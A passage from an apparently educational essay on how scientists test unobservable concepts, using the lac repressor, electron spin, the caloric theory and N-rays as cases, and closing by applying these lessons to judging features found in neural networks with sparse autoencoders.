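The quick start in the first cross fit both hypotheses. An i⁻ female would either already contain inducer or lack repressor, and in both cases an incoming z⁺ gene could start work immediately. (The speed still surprised the experimenters, because most biologists expected a new gene to need time to build up stable machinery. This helped lead Jacob and others to messenger RNA.) The hypotheses differed in their predictions for later enzyme production. If the i⁻ gene made an inducer, it would still be there after two hours, and the cells should have kept making enzyme.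 A newly arrived i⁺ gene that made a repressor would need time to produce enough of it to shut z⁺ off.

Synthesis might also have stopped because the mated cells were dying or running out of materials. Adding an inducer ruled this out, because the cells, now ordinary inducible bacteria, then continued to make the enzyme.

Jacob later recognised the same pattern in a different experiment. Some bacteria carry the DNA of a dormant virus. In 1956 he and Wollman had mated males carrying such a virus with females that had none, and more than half of the males gave rise to mated cells that burst and released virus. In the opposite cross the virus stayed dormant. Buc (2015), in *A faith in the coherence of the living world*, recounts that Monod at first resisted the comparison. If the comparison was right, the contents of the female cell were repressing the virus's genes just as they repressed z.

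One version of the internal inducer hypothesis still fit these results. In this version, every cell makes an inducer, and i⁺ makes something that destroys it. An i⁻ female would then be full of inducer, the product of the incoming i⁺ gene would gradually remove it, and enzyme synthesis would start and stop just as it did in the experiment. An i⁺ female would never have any inducer. Monod's group had followed radioactive inducers through the cell and found no sign that the cell altered them chemically. This made a destroyer less likely, but an internal inducer could have been a different substance from the ones they tested. The mating experiment showed that i⁺ makes something that stops enzyme synthesis, but not where it acts.

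### Analogy or deduction?

*The discovery of archaea* (Fry, 2024) summarises a dispute among philosophers about how Pardee, Jacob and Monod reached their hypothesis. Kenneth Schaffner argued that they deduced the repressor from their experimental results, and that the same kind of reasoning led them to the idea and justified it. Marcel Weber replied that they reached it by analogy with enzymes that cells were already known to repress, and justified it afterwards by different reasoning.

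Monod's recollections mostly support Weber. He and Melvin Cohn had already discussed whether an inducer might work by blocking an inhibitor, but they did not take the idea seriously and named it the "theory of double bluff". Then Leo Szilard, a physicist who had turned to biology, proposed much the same idea at a seminar in Paris. He suggested that inducers might work by lifting repression, since cells could evidently repress some enzymes. Monod was convinced immediately, which he admitted was long before he could be certain.

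But the first results of the mating experiment had just come in when Szilard spoke, and Monod saw that they fitted his suggestion. Schaffner is therefore right that the data helped produce the hypothesis as well as support it. Monod was also recalling these events several years later, so the order of his thoughts is hard to reconstruct.

The strength of the evidence depends little on who is right. In the second cross, as with the spectral doublets, the hypothesis had no adjustable numbers. A repressor already present in the female has to prevent synthesis from the start, so the appearance of enzyme would have contradicted the hypothesis. The two-hour delay is weaker evidence, since the hypothesis would have fitted one hour or three equally well.

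### Separating the transmitter from the receiver

If a repressor blocks the synthesis of certain proteins, it must act on something specific to those proteins. Jacob compared the repressor to a radio signal that keeps two doors shut. Each door has its own receiver, and two transmitters send out the same signal. If one transmitter breaks, the other keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, its door opens while the other door stays shut.

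In a cell with two sets of the lactose genes, damage to i should therefore have a different effect from damage to the receiver. A cell with one damaged copy of i should behave normally, because the good copy supplies repressor to both sets. A damaged receiver should leave the genes next to it switched on, however much repressor the cell contains, and should not affect the other set. Jacob, Perrin and colleagues named the receiver the operator and set out these consequences in *L'opéron* (1960).

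To test them, they needed cells that would keep two sets of genes for many generations, which mated cells seldom do. They used the sex factor F, a small separate piece of DNA, in a form that had picked up the lactose genes from a chromosome. A bacterium with this factor has one set of the genes on its chromosome and another on the factor. To tell which set was active, they gave one set a version of z that makes a faulty protein, which digests nothing but which antibodies can detect.

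Without an inducer, the cells made substantial amounts of whichever protein was encoded next to the damaged operator. The z gene on the other piece of DNA still worked only with an inducer.

| What the mutation damages | Enzyme without inducer? | Enzyme with inducer? | Effect in a cell that also has a normal set of genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene i (i⁻) | Yes | Yes | None: the normal i controls both sets |
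| Operator (oᶜ) | Yes | Yes | Genes on the same DNA molecule stay on |
| The repressor's response to inducer (iˢ, "super-repressed") | No | No | Both sets stay off |

Biologists had constitutive i⁻ mutants long before they had the repressor hypothesis, so these mutants were not a prediction, but the operator mutants probably were. Jacob recalled that he and his colleagues worked out what operator mutants should do and then searched for them, encouraged by similar mutants in viruses. Buc recalls instead that candidates were already in the laboratory. The method in *L'opéron* supports Jacob. The group started with cells that had two good copies of i, which suits a search for operator mutants rather than i mutants because damage to one copy of i would have changed nothing.

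Jacob and colleagues also predicted that some operator mutations would permanently shut down the whole group of genes, and they reported several mutants that seemed to confirm this. In the mid-1960s Jonathan Beckwith and others found that the damage in these mutants was actually inside gene z. It cut the enzyme short and also reduced the output of the genes beyond z. Biologists kept the concept of the operator because the evidence from the oᶜ mutants did not depend on the mistaken result.

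It is less clear whether anyone predicted the super-repressed mutants. In his lecture, Monod derives them from the hypothesis. A repressor must recognise both the inducer and the operator, so a mutation could stop it from responding to the inducer while still letting it bind the operator. A cell with this mutation could never make the enzyme, and its repressor would also shut off a normal set of genes in the same cell. But Monod does not say whether he reasoned this way before he had a mutant, and he and Jacob had already described one in their long review of 1961.

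The super-repressed mutants still ruled out a possibility that had worried Monod, that one molecule might recognise the inducer and another the operator. Mutations that abolished either ability lay in the same gene and, as far as anyone could tell, affected the same molecule.

*Superrepressors of the lac Operon* describes a larger family of these mutants, most of which responded to some inducers at higher concentrations than normal cells need. A repressor would behave this way if it bound inducers weakly, bound the operator too tightly, or bound the inducer without changing shape. Experiments on living cells could not distinguish between these explanations.

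### Wrong about the material

Jacob and Monod at first thought the repressor was RNA. *Repressor and Its Action* traces the idea to reports that cells kept making repressor in the presence of inhibitors that should have stopped them from making any protein. RNA also seemed a good candidate because it can recognise a stretch of DNA by pairing with it base by base.

Monod came to doubt on theoretical grounds that the repressor was RNA. The repressor also has to recognise the inducer, a small sugar-like molecule, and he thought that probably only proteins could do that. He was right that the repressor is a protein, but RNA can also recognise small molecules. In 2002 biologists discovered that bacteria have riboswitches, stretches of RNA that control genes by binding such molecules directly.

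The better argument came from "nonsense" mutations, which put a stop signal in the middle of a gene's instructions, so the cell leaves the protein unfinished. Some bacteria have a second mutation, a suppressor, which makes them read through the stop signal and finish the protein. A suppressor can help only if the gene's final product is a protein, because cells read stop signals only when building a protein. In 1965 Suzanne Bourgeois, Melvin Cohn and Leslie Orgel showed that suppressors restored normal control in some i⁻ mutants, so gene i had to make a protein.

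This correction did not damage the rest of the theory. The mating experiment depended on i⁺ making a substance that spreads through the cell and stops synthesis, and the operator experiments depended on that substance having a target. Either an RNA molecule or a protein could do this, so the repressor's material, like the electron's radius, was not a working posit. The material was also not part of the repressor's definition, which specified only a role.

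The genetic evidence also did not show how the repressor works. Gilbert and Müller-Hill, in *The Lactose Repressor*, point out that it might have blocked the copying of DNA into messenger RNA, or attached to the messenger and kept the cell from reading it. It might not have needed to bind anything permanently, since a chemical change to the target would have had the same effect. Mitchell Lewis reports that Jacob and Monod favoured the messenger as the target. To settle these questions, somebody had to isolate the repressor.

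### A few molecules in each cell

Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor at Harvard in 1966, while Mark Ptashne was pursuing the repressor of a bacterial virus. In *Irrepressible*, an interview with Gitschier, Ptashne explained why others had failed. Biochemists usually track an enzyme through purification by the reaction it speeds up, but repressors do not speed up any known reaction, and each cell was likely to contain very few of them.

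Gilbert and Müller-Hill looked instead for something that binds an inducer. They used IPTG, a thiogalactoside, in radioactive form:

1. They broke open bacteria and put the extracted proteins in a bag with pores too small for proteins to pass through.
2. They placed the bag in a solution of radioactive IPTG, which moves freely through the pores until its concentration is the same on both sides.
3. If a protein in the bag binds IPTG, the bag ends up with some extra, and so with more radioactivity than the same volume of liquid outside.

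Gilbert and Müller-Hill expected even the undiluted contents of a cell to hold only about 5% more IPTG than the liquid outside. They estimated that a cell has about ten repressor molecules for each copy of gene i, each with four binding sites for an inducer. In a cell with a volume of 10⁻¹⁵ litres, that comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ moles of sites per litre. IPTG fills half of the sites at about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ moles per litre, and dividing the first concentration by the second gives the 5%. Gilbert and Müller-Hill therefore first found a mutant that responded to unusually low concentrations of IPTG, and looked for the repressor in that. The mutant's repressor bound IPTG about twice as tightly as the normal one, and they used the assay to follow it as they purified it.

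Binding to IPTG could not by itself show that a protein was the repressor, because other proteins also bind substances like IPTG. Monod's group had learned how easy it is to misidentify a protein. While trying to isolate the one that brings lactose into the cell, they found a different protein that the same inducers switch on, and for several weeks they mistook it for the one they wanted.

Gilbert and Müller-Hill used mutants as controls. Extracts from i⁻ cells did not bind IPTG, and neither did extracts from super-repressed cells, whose repressor should be present but unable to bind an inducer. Extracts from the mutant that needed less IPTG bound it more tightly. Each change in gene i altered binding in the test tube as they expected from the behavior of the living cells, which would be a strange coincidence if they had the wrong protein.

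The repressor makes up less than 0.002% of the protein in a normal cell. Gilbert and Müller-Hill later found mutants that produce much more of it, which made it far easier to study. The repressor consists of four identical chains of 360 amino acids each.

They still had to show that this protein binds the operator. In 1967 they mixed radioactive repressor with DNA that contained the lactose genes and spun the mixture in a centrifuge. DNA molecules are much larger than the repressor and sink faster. The radioactivity sank with the DNA, so the repressor was attached to it. Beyreuther notes in *Chemical Structure and Functional Organization of lac Repressor from Escherichia coli* that this happened only when there was no IPTG. The repressor also did not sink with DNA from operator mutants.

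This excluded the surviving version of the internal inducer, since a protein that only destroyed inducers would not be expected to bind to the operator. It also showed that the operator is a piece of DNA. Later, researchers used an enzyme to digest the DNA around a bound repressor. The repressor protected about 27 base pairs (the units of the DNA sequence), and every known operator mutation lay within them. This chemical method identified the same site that Jacob's group had inferred entirely from the behaviour of mutants, without using any of that evidence.

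### Hacking: using something to find out about something else

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that the best evidence for an unobservable thing comes from using it to investigate something else. Scientists have good reason to call it real when they understand its causal powers well enough to build devices that use them in this way. Experimenting on the thing itself is not enough, because it might turn out not to exist. Hacking became convinced when he heard that physicists sprayed positrons (particles like electrons, but with positive charge) onto a metal ball to change its charge. "If you can spray them then they are real," he wrote.

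His main example involves electron spin. In the late 1970s, physicists at Stanford built a source of electrons whose spins mostly pointed the same way relative to their motion, and fired the electrons at atomic nuclei. When they reversed the spins, the number of scattered electrons changed by roughly one part in 10,000. The physicists were using spin to study the weak nuclear force, not testing whether electrons have spin.

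The repressor met this standard only after 1967, because the work from 1959 to 1967 was all aimed at the repressor itself. Bradford's *The lac Operon* describes how molecular biologists use it to switch chosen genes on and off, even in mammalian cells, which have no such switch of their own. The biologist Jim Maher uses it to study how stiff DNA is, because the repressor can hold two separate operators at once and bend the DNA between them into a loop. He told Bradford that his group does not do this out of interest in lactose. Other researchers noticed that the two halves of the natural operator are not quite mirror images, so they made a perfectly symmetrical version, which the repressor bound ten times more tightly.

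Hacking's criterion is therefore demanding, and biologists accepted the repressor before it met that standard. The main objection, however, is that the criterion may be too generous. David Resnik argued in 1994 that builders cannot learn what makes a device work just from its success. To say that they are using electrons, rather than something else with similar effects, they need a theory of electrons that they already have reason to believe. Monod's tryptophan experiment illustrates the problem. He and Cohen-Bazire could shut off an enzyme whenever they liked, but they wrongly believed they were doing so by blocking an internal inducer.

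Hacking could reply that they had produced only one effect, whereas biologists have used the lac repressor in many ways that depend on different properties. Biologists are therefore very unlikely to be wrong that it exists. But this reply depends on comparing what different experiments assume, so it relies on more than the ability to manipulate something.

### Woodward: what counts as an intervention

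James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) asks when changing one thing shows that it causes another. Let X be the amount of working repressor in a cell and Y the rate at which the cell makes the enzyme. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if, under some conditions, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention has to meet four requirements:

1. It changes X.
2. It takes control of X away from whatever normally determines it.
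3. It affects Y only by way of X.
4. It does not tend to occur together with other causes of Y.

The third requirement is usually the hardest to meet, including when researchers ablate or steer a feature in a neural network. Feeding bacteria lactose does not meet it, because lactose is food, and a well-fed cell might make more enzyme for that reason alone. Thiogalactosides avoid this problem because the bacteria cannot digest them. An inducer might also act through the enzyme itself. Monod, Perrin and Jacob tested this with mutants whose altered enzyme no longer bound galactosides, and induction still worked normally.

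The mating experiment was cruder because a male bacterium injects a long piece of chromosome. The i⁺ gene therefore arrived with many others, and in principle one of those could have stopped synthesis. The later experiments removed most of this doubt by using a small fragment of DNA and comparing cells that differed by single mutations.

Critics object that Woodward's account is circular because it explains causes through interventions, then defines an intervention as something that causes a change in X. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler. He replies that the circularity is harmless in practice because researchers can check that an intervention meets the requirements without knowing whether X causes Y. This answers the logical objection, but it requires researchers to have a good deal of other causal knowledge before they begin. Monod's group could rule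 out nutrition and the enzyme because biochemists already knew something about both, but the group could not have ruled out a route that nobody had thought of.

Before 1966, researchers could not change the amount of repressor directly. They changed gene i and inferred that it acted through some product. By Woodward's requirements, this evidence justifies the claim that gene i controls the enzyme. The claim that it does so through a single molecule also needed evidence from super-repressed mutants and, eventually, the isolated protein.

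Woodward also stresses that a causal relationship may hold only within certain limits. Removing the repressor has a large effect when glucose is scarce but a much smaller one when it is plentiful. This is because the lactose genes also need an activator, a protein that helps the cell start copying them and works only when glucose is low. Jacob and Monod had not found the activator in their experiments. All the systems they had analysed in 1961 worked by repression, and Buc writes that biologists accepted this coincidence as a general rule for too long.

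## Wrong concepts that passed the same tests

Some wrong concepts have passed the same kinds of test as spin, entropy and the repressor. Physicists have confirmed a prediction made in advance, derived an exact formula, changed a freezing point at will and reproduced one another's observations, and each time they were wrong about what explained the result.

### Two beams for the wrong reason

In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which Arnold Sommerfeld extended, an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. In 1916 Sommerfeld and Peter Debye added that an orbit can tilt only at certain angles to a magnetic field. Few physicists took this literally. As Toennies, Schmidt-Böcking and colleagues (2011) recount in *Otto Stern (1888-1969)*, Debye himself called it only a computational recipe, and Otto Stern proposed a test in 1921 to prove the idea wrong.

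An electron in orbit is a small magnet. If the orbit has one unit of angular momentum, its magnetic strength along the field can be +1, 0 or −1 Bohr magneton. Bohr had argued that the middle value was impossible because the orbit would be unstable, so a beam of atoms should split in two in an uneven magnetic field. In classical physics, the atoms would point in every direction and the beam would only widen.

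In 1922, Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms past a magnet 3.5 centimetres long and found that the atoms landed in two lines 0.22 millimetres apart. From this they calculated that each atom had a magnetic moment of one Bohr magneton, as predicted. Pakvasa (2018), in *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment and the Electron Spin*, quotes Pauli's message to Gerlach that this "should convert even the non-believer Stern".

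The theory had predicted both results, though Stern had hoped the theory would fail. But the outer electron of a silver atom has no orbital angular momentum, and the atom's magnetism comes from that electron's spin. The strength of the magnetism along the field, in Bohr magnetons, is g × m, where m is the angular momentum along the field in units of ħ.

| Source of the magnetism | g | m | g × m |
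|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit (Bohr and Sommerfeld) | 1 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Spin | 2 | +½ or −½ | +1 or −1 |

The experiment measures only the product, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. The number of beams was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Without Bohr's rule against the middle value, the theory would have predicted three beams. Pakvasa thinks Bohr based the rule more on his dislike of that orbit than on any real argument.

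Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest saw a problem within weeks. They calculated that the atoms would need more than a hundred years to line up with the field by giving off radiation, but the atoms crossed the magnet in a tiny fraction of a second. The problem concerned how the atoms line up, and it did not suggest that their magnetism came from something other than an orbit.

According to Pakvasa, physicists recognised the mistake in 1927. Taken alone, Phipps and Taylor's two beams of hydrogen still fitted Bohr's theory, but R. G. J. Fraser found that hydrogen atoms are spherical, and an atom with a single flat orbit would not be.

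Physicists could also have found the mistake by measuring g separately. The Zeeman patterns of sodium, which, like silver, has one outer electron, give g = 2 for the lowest level. If g × m is 1, then m must be ½. In 1922, however, physicists still attributed the value g = 2 to the atom's core.

Much of what Stern and Gerlach established is still accepted. *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment Revisited* (Schmidt-Böcking et al., 2016) credits them with showing that angular momentum comes in fixed steps and that a silver atom has a magnetic moment of about one Bohr magneton. Only the explanation of the magnetism's source had to change.

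### The right formula without spin

Some of hydrogen's spectral lines are really pairs of lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. We now attribute it to spin, but Sommerfeld derived it in 1916, nine years before Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit's note on the spinning electron:

1. An electron can move in an ellipse as well as a circle. The whole number n sets the length of the ellipse, and a second whole number k, from 1 to n, sets its shape. The lower k is, the narrower the ellipse.
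2. Without relativity, all ellipses with the same n have the same energy.
3. On a narrow ellipse the electron passes close to the nucleus and moves very fast there. In relativity its mass then increases, which makes the whole ellipse slowly turn and slightly lowers the energy.

For hydrogen, the energy in electronvolts is very nearly

E = −(13.6/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

where α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. At n = 2, k can be 1 or 2, so n/k is 2 or 1, and the two energies differ by 13.6α²/16, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts. That is 0.365 waves per centimetre, the same gap that spin gives once we include Thomas's correction.

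Sommerfeld had no adjustable number he could tune to get this result. Friedrich Paschen's measurements on ionised helium seemed to confirm it. Heisenberg still wrote in February 1925 that "the hydrogen atom is in good shape", as Vickers (2018) notes in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*. In 1928, Dirac's equation gave exactly the same energies. Ralph Kronig, who had thought of the rotating electron before Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit, later called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

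In *Torus quantization for spinning particles*, Keppeler explains the coincidence by deriving an approximate version of Dirac's theory that still contains orbits. Sommerfeld had assumed that an orbit's angular momentum is a whole number of units. Treating the electron as a wave adds ½ to that number. Spin then adds or subtracts another ½, so the result is a whole number again. The same happens to the number that describes the electron's motion towards and away from the nucleus. Sommerfeld left out both corrections, which cancel for hydrogen.

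If we make only one of the corrections, the formula fails. In 1925 Erwin Schrödinger combined relativity with wave mechanics but left out spin, which puts l + ½ in place of k, where l is the orbital angular momentum. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, compares the formulas:

| Theory | In place of k | Values at n = 2 | Gap (waves per cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld: orbits, no spin | k | 1 and 2 | 0.365 |
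| Schrödinger: waves, no spin | l + ½ | ½ and 1½ | 0.97 |
| Dirac: waves and spin | j + ½ | 1 and 2 | 0.365 |

In Dirac's formula, j is the total angular momentum, including spin. Schrödinger predicted a gap 8/3 times the correct width, and he withdrew the paper. His theory was closer to the truth than Sommerfeld's, because electrons do behave as waves, but its prediction was less accurate.

Sommerfeld's energies were correct, so checking them could not reveal his mistake. But to predict a spectrum, physicists also need to know which jumps between energy levels occur. Vickers reports that they tried six sets of rules for this between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted completely. The "forbidden" helium line that Goudsmit explained in 1925 was one of these failures. Keppeler adds that Sommerfeld's method could not give the correct number of states at each energy.

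Even Dirac's formula is slightly wrong. It gives two kinds of state at n = 2 exactly the same energy, but measurements show a small difference, called the Lamb shift. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a course in quantum mechanics, attributes this difference to the electron's interaction with the electromagnetic field.

### Ice under pressure

According to the caloric theory, heat is a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. Sadi Carnot used this idea to explain heat engines. He thought they produce work as heat falls from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water turns a mill. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson used Carnot's theory to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, an effect nobody had seen.

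William had noticed that, by Carnot's reasoning, someone could freeze water at 0 °C without spending any work. James objected that water expands as it freezes and can push a piston, so this would produce work from nothing. He concluded in *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* that water under pressure must freeze at a lower temperature. To calculate how much lower, he imagined an engine filled with ice:

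1. Press down on the ice at 0 °C while a lake at the same temperature supplies heat. The ice shrinks from 1.087 cubic feet to 1 cubic foot as it melts.
2. Insulate the cylinder and raise the pressure by p. The freezing point falls by t degrees, and the mixture cools with it.
3. Place the cylinder on a lake at −t. The water freezes, expands by 0.087 cubic feet and pushes the piston back against the higher pressure.
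4. Insulate the cylinder and lower the pressure again. The mixture returns to 0 °C.

Each cycle yields 0.087p foot-pounds of work and moves 4,925 units of heat down through t degrees. One unit warms a pound of water by 1 °C. Measurements on steam implied that each unit yields 4.97 foot-pounds for every degree it falls, and by Carnot's principle the same must hold for ice. So 4,925 × 4.97 × t = 0.087p. When p is one atmosphere, or 2,120 pounds per square foot, t is 0.0075 °C.

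William tested this in a strong glass cylinder full of ice and water. His thermometer contained ether, because mercury was not sensitive enough, and he sealed it inside a glass tube so that the pressure could not squeeze it. The reading fell each time he applied pressure and rose each time he released it. Converted to Celsius, the drop was 0.059 degrees at 8.1 atmospheres (the theory predicted 0.061) and 0.129 degrees at 16.8 atmospheres (the theory predicted 0.126). In *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850), he admitted that such close agreement must be partly luck, because the method was so crude.

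This was a novel prediction, correct to within a few per cent and confirmed by a direct intervention. It strengthened William's faith in Carnot's theory, according to New World Encyclopedia's *William Thomson, 1st Baron Kelvin*. But within a couple of years, James Joule's experiments on turning work into heat had persuaded him. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat*, William cited Humphry Davy, who had melted two pieces of ice by rubbing them together and concluded that "caloric does not exist".

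The prediction was right because it hardly depended on the mistake. In step 3, James assumed that the ice gives back all the heat it took in, though he admitted in a footnote that this raised questions nobody could yet answer. The engine actually turns a tiny part of the heat into work. At one extra atmosphere the work is about 184 foot-pounds, while the heat is equivalent to nearly 7 million, so the assumption is wrong by less than 3 parts in 100,000. The important assumptions were that nobody can get work from nothing and that heat yields the same work whatever the substance. Clausius soon derived the second without caloric.

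In 1880 James Dewar relied on the effect to check a pressure gauge, as he describes in *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure*. By Hacking's standard, using the effect as a tool is good evidence that pressure lowers the freezing point, but it doesn't support the theory that led the Thomsons to look for the effect.

### N-rays and the missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. He detected the rays by eye. In a dark room, a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen seemed to brighten slightly when they struck it. An aluminium prism appeared to spread the rays into a spectrum, and he measured their wavelengths. Dozens of other researchers, most of them French, also reported N-rays, including some emitted by nerves and muscles.

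Sparks, screens and photographs all seemed to give the same result, but these methods shared a weakness, because the observer usually knew when the rays were supposed to be present. Even with the photographs, an assistant moved the plate by hand and could easily expose one side for longer.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904 and reported the visit in a letter to *Nature*. While an observer read out the positions of the spectral lines, Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. The readings stayed the same, although nothing was left to bend the rays. He also replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same size, and the observers still saw the effect.

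Removing the prism was a null control, a trial in which the researcher knows there should be nothing to find. It worked only because the observer did not know the prism was gone. Many physicists outside France had already failed to see N-rays, but the rays were supposedly so faint that these failures were easy to blame on poor eyesight or lack of practice. Wood's test avoided that excuse by using an observer who claimed to see N-rays.

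A control like this would not have exposed the mistakes about silver, hydrogen or ice. Unlike N-rays, the two beams in the Stern-Gerlach experiment were real. Stern and Gerlach did run the experiment without a magnetic field and saw a single line, as expected whether the magnetism came from an orbit or from spin.

### Would success be a miracle?

Philosophers called scientific realists think a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least approximately true. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that if electrons did not exist, we would have to attribute the behaviour of our instruments to countless lucky accidents. In 1975 Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". People can make this no-miracles argument about any concept that predicts well, including one inside a neural network.

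Bas van Fraassen offered a different explanation in 1980. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones that survive are bound to be successful. Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why scientists have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, a school's policy of admitting only good swimmers explains why its students swim well, but not how any of them learned to swim.

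The no-miracles argument also depends on how common true theories are, as P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in 2004. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed theories is true, true theories always pass a certain test, and false ones pass it 1 time in 20. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 true ones and 495 false ones will pass, so about five out of six theories that pass are false. Nobody knows the real proportions, which makes it hard to apply the argument to science as a whole.

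In 1981 Larry Laudan challenged the argument by listing successful theories that scientists now reject, including the caloric theory and the theory that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. His argument, known as the pessimistic induction, is that if so many successful theories turned out to be false, ours probably will too. Realists reply that many of the theories on his list were immature or never made precise new predictions. That reply does not address Sommerfeld's formula, which was not on the list.

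A wrong theory can pass a test by luck if its errors cancel. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes how this happened with Paul Drude's theory of 1900, which treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls. Drude used it to calculate the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity, which depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, his theory makes the squared speed about 100 times too small and the heat capacity about 100 times too large, so the result is wrong only by a factor of about two. Drude also made a slip in his calculation that doubled the result and made it look even better. Correcting just one of the two large errors would make the prediction about 100 times worse. Schrödinger ran into the same problem when he corrected Sommerfeld's mechanics but not his neglect of spin.

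Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford studied nineteenth-century theories of heredity and found that scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concluded that we are probably missing such alternatives too.

Spin was an unconceived alternative in this sense for Sommerfeld in 1916. It was less clearly one for Stern and Gerlach, because Arthur Compton had suggested in 1921 that the electron might spin, though nobody connected his idea with their beams. Stanford's argument is weaker where an experiment leaves few possibilities open. The mating experiment with bacteria showed that gene i⁺ makes something that stops enzyme synthesis, and biologists could conclude this without imagining every possible mechanism.

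### Trusting only the parts that did the work

Many realists now accept that successful theories can be badly wrong, but argue that a successful prediction supports only the parts of the theory used to derive it. Stathis Psillos defended this view in 1994 with a study of the caloric theory. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that the theory's successful laws did not depend on the assumption that heat is a material substance. The freezing of ice fits this view well, since the conservation of heat made almost no difference to the result. The law for insulated gases is a harder case, because theorists first derived it from the idea that heat is a fluid.

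Sommerfeld's formula is an even harder case, because he derived it by calculating how fast an electron moves at each point of its ellipse, and modern physics has no such ellipses. Vickers rejects the reply that nobody should have believed the theory, given its trouble with jumps between energy levels. He argues that most physicists at the time thought its successes far outweighed its failures, and that philosophers who know that the theory was later replaced are poor judges of what was reasonable. Even so, the failures were a reason to trust the theory's energies more than its orbits.

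In 2012 Vickers thought it almost certainly impossible to rescue realism in this case. By 2018 he had changed his mind, for three reasons:

1. Sommerfeld's whole numbers were more specific than necessary. In the theory without relativity, adding ½ to both quantum numbers changes nothing, because the energy depends only on their sum, which we can relabel as n.
2. Dirac did not assume spin. It followed from making quantum mechanics relativistic, just as the turning of the ellipse followed from making Sommerfeld's orbits relativistic.
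3. Spin and the turning ellipse play the same role, since each provides what the theory needs to conserve angular momentum. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn showed in 1983 that the step Sommerfeld used to remove the turning from his equations matches a step that removes spin from Dirac's.

On this view, the working posit was something more abstract than an orbit, and both theories contain it.

The first reason is the weak one. Once we include relativity, adding ½ to both numbers does change the energies, and the gap at n = 2 becomes 8/3 times too wide. Vickers replies that nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what difference it makes. But physicists can make atoms in which a pion, a particle without spin, replaces an electron. They calculate the energies of these atoms by starting from Schrödinger's formula, not Sommerfeld's. So Sommerfeld's formula works for electrons only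 because they have spin ½, and nothing in his theory indicated this.

### Trusting only the mathematics

John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989, the view that we should trust a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are made of. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, and from this he derived equations for how much light glass reflects. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism kept the equations, but physicists later gave up the ether. Structural realism explains Fresnel's success without requiring us to believe in the ether.

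Dirac's theory kept Sommerfeld's formula and changed only the meaning of one symbol, which seems to make the formula an ideal example for structural realists. Vickers's own defence is structural too, since he concludes that Sommerfeld's theory contained enough structural truth. But other parts of Sommerfeld's mathematics did not survive. It could not produce the eight states that Dirac's theory has at n = 2, four at each energy, and its rules for jumps between states were also wrong. Trusting all of his mathematics is therefore too much, but a structural realist who trusts only the energy formula believes little more than what Paschen measured. This is close to Newman's complaint that a claim about bare structure has almost no content.

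Structural realists also need to say which parts of a theory to trust before another theory replaces it. Stanford has argued in a similar case that scientists of the time could not have made sense of dividing their theory this way. Vickers agrees that physicists in 1916 could not have cleanly separated the structure from the orbits, but thinks they should have become much more confident in the structure and only slightly more confident in the orbits.

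Researchers can find out what a prediction depends on by changing an assumption and repeating the calculation. Physicists in 1916 could have added ½ to Sommerfeld's whole numbers. The predicted gap between spectral lines would have been far too wide, and they would have concluded that the whole numbers were right and his theory was more secure. They would have had to think of spin to see that the halves belonged there.

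## Predictions drawn from concepts inside neural networks

A novel prediction about a neural network is a consequence that researchers derive from a feature and state before testing, for inputs or tasks that they did not use to find the feature. Many reported features have not yet been tested this way, and the only evidence for them is that they fit the activations and examples used to find them. A successful prediction would still not prove that a feature is real, since Sommerfeld predicted the spectrum of hydrogen almost perfectly from electron orbits that do not exist.

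Known results can also be strong evidence for a concept if nobody could have adjusted the concept to fit them, as was the case with spectral doublets and electron spin. Researchers who study neural networks can rarely show this, because they can try hundreds of layers, thresholds and labels in an afternoon and keep whichever combination works. Stating the prediction first prevents them from choosing the combination to fit the result.

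### Why a good fit is not a prediction

Training adjusts a sparse autoencoder until it reconstructs activations well, so good reconstruction mainly shows that the training worked. In the toy network from earlier, an input with French text at strength 2 and digits at strength 1 produces the activation (2, 1). If French text and digits occurred together in this proportion in all the training inputs, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single feature along (0.89, 0.45), which has strength 2.24 for this input. Training would favour this feature over the true pair, because the penalty depends on the total strength, and the strengths of the true pair add up to 3.

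The mistake shows up on an input with digits and no French. Its activation is (0, 1), but the single feature reconstructs it as (0.4, 0.2). Researchers can also check reconstruction on text they left out of training, to guard against fitting coincidences in the training data. This check would not reveal the mistake if French and digits also occurred together in the new text.

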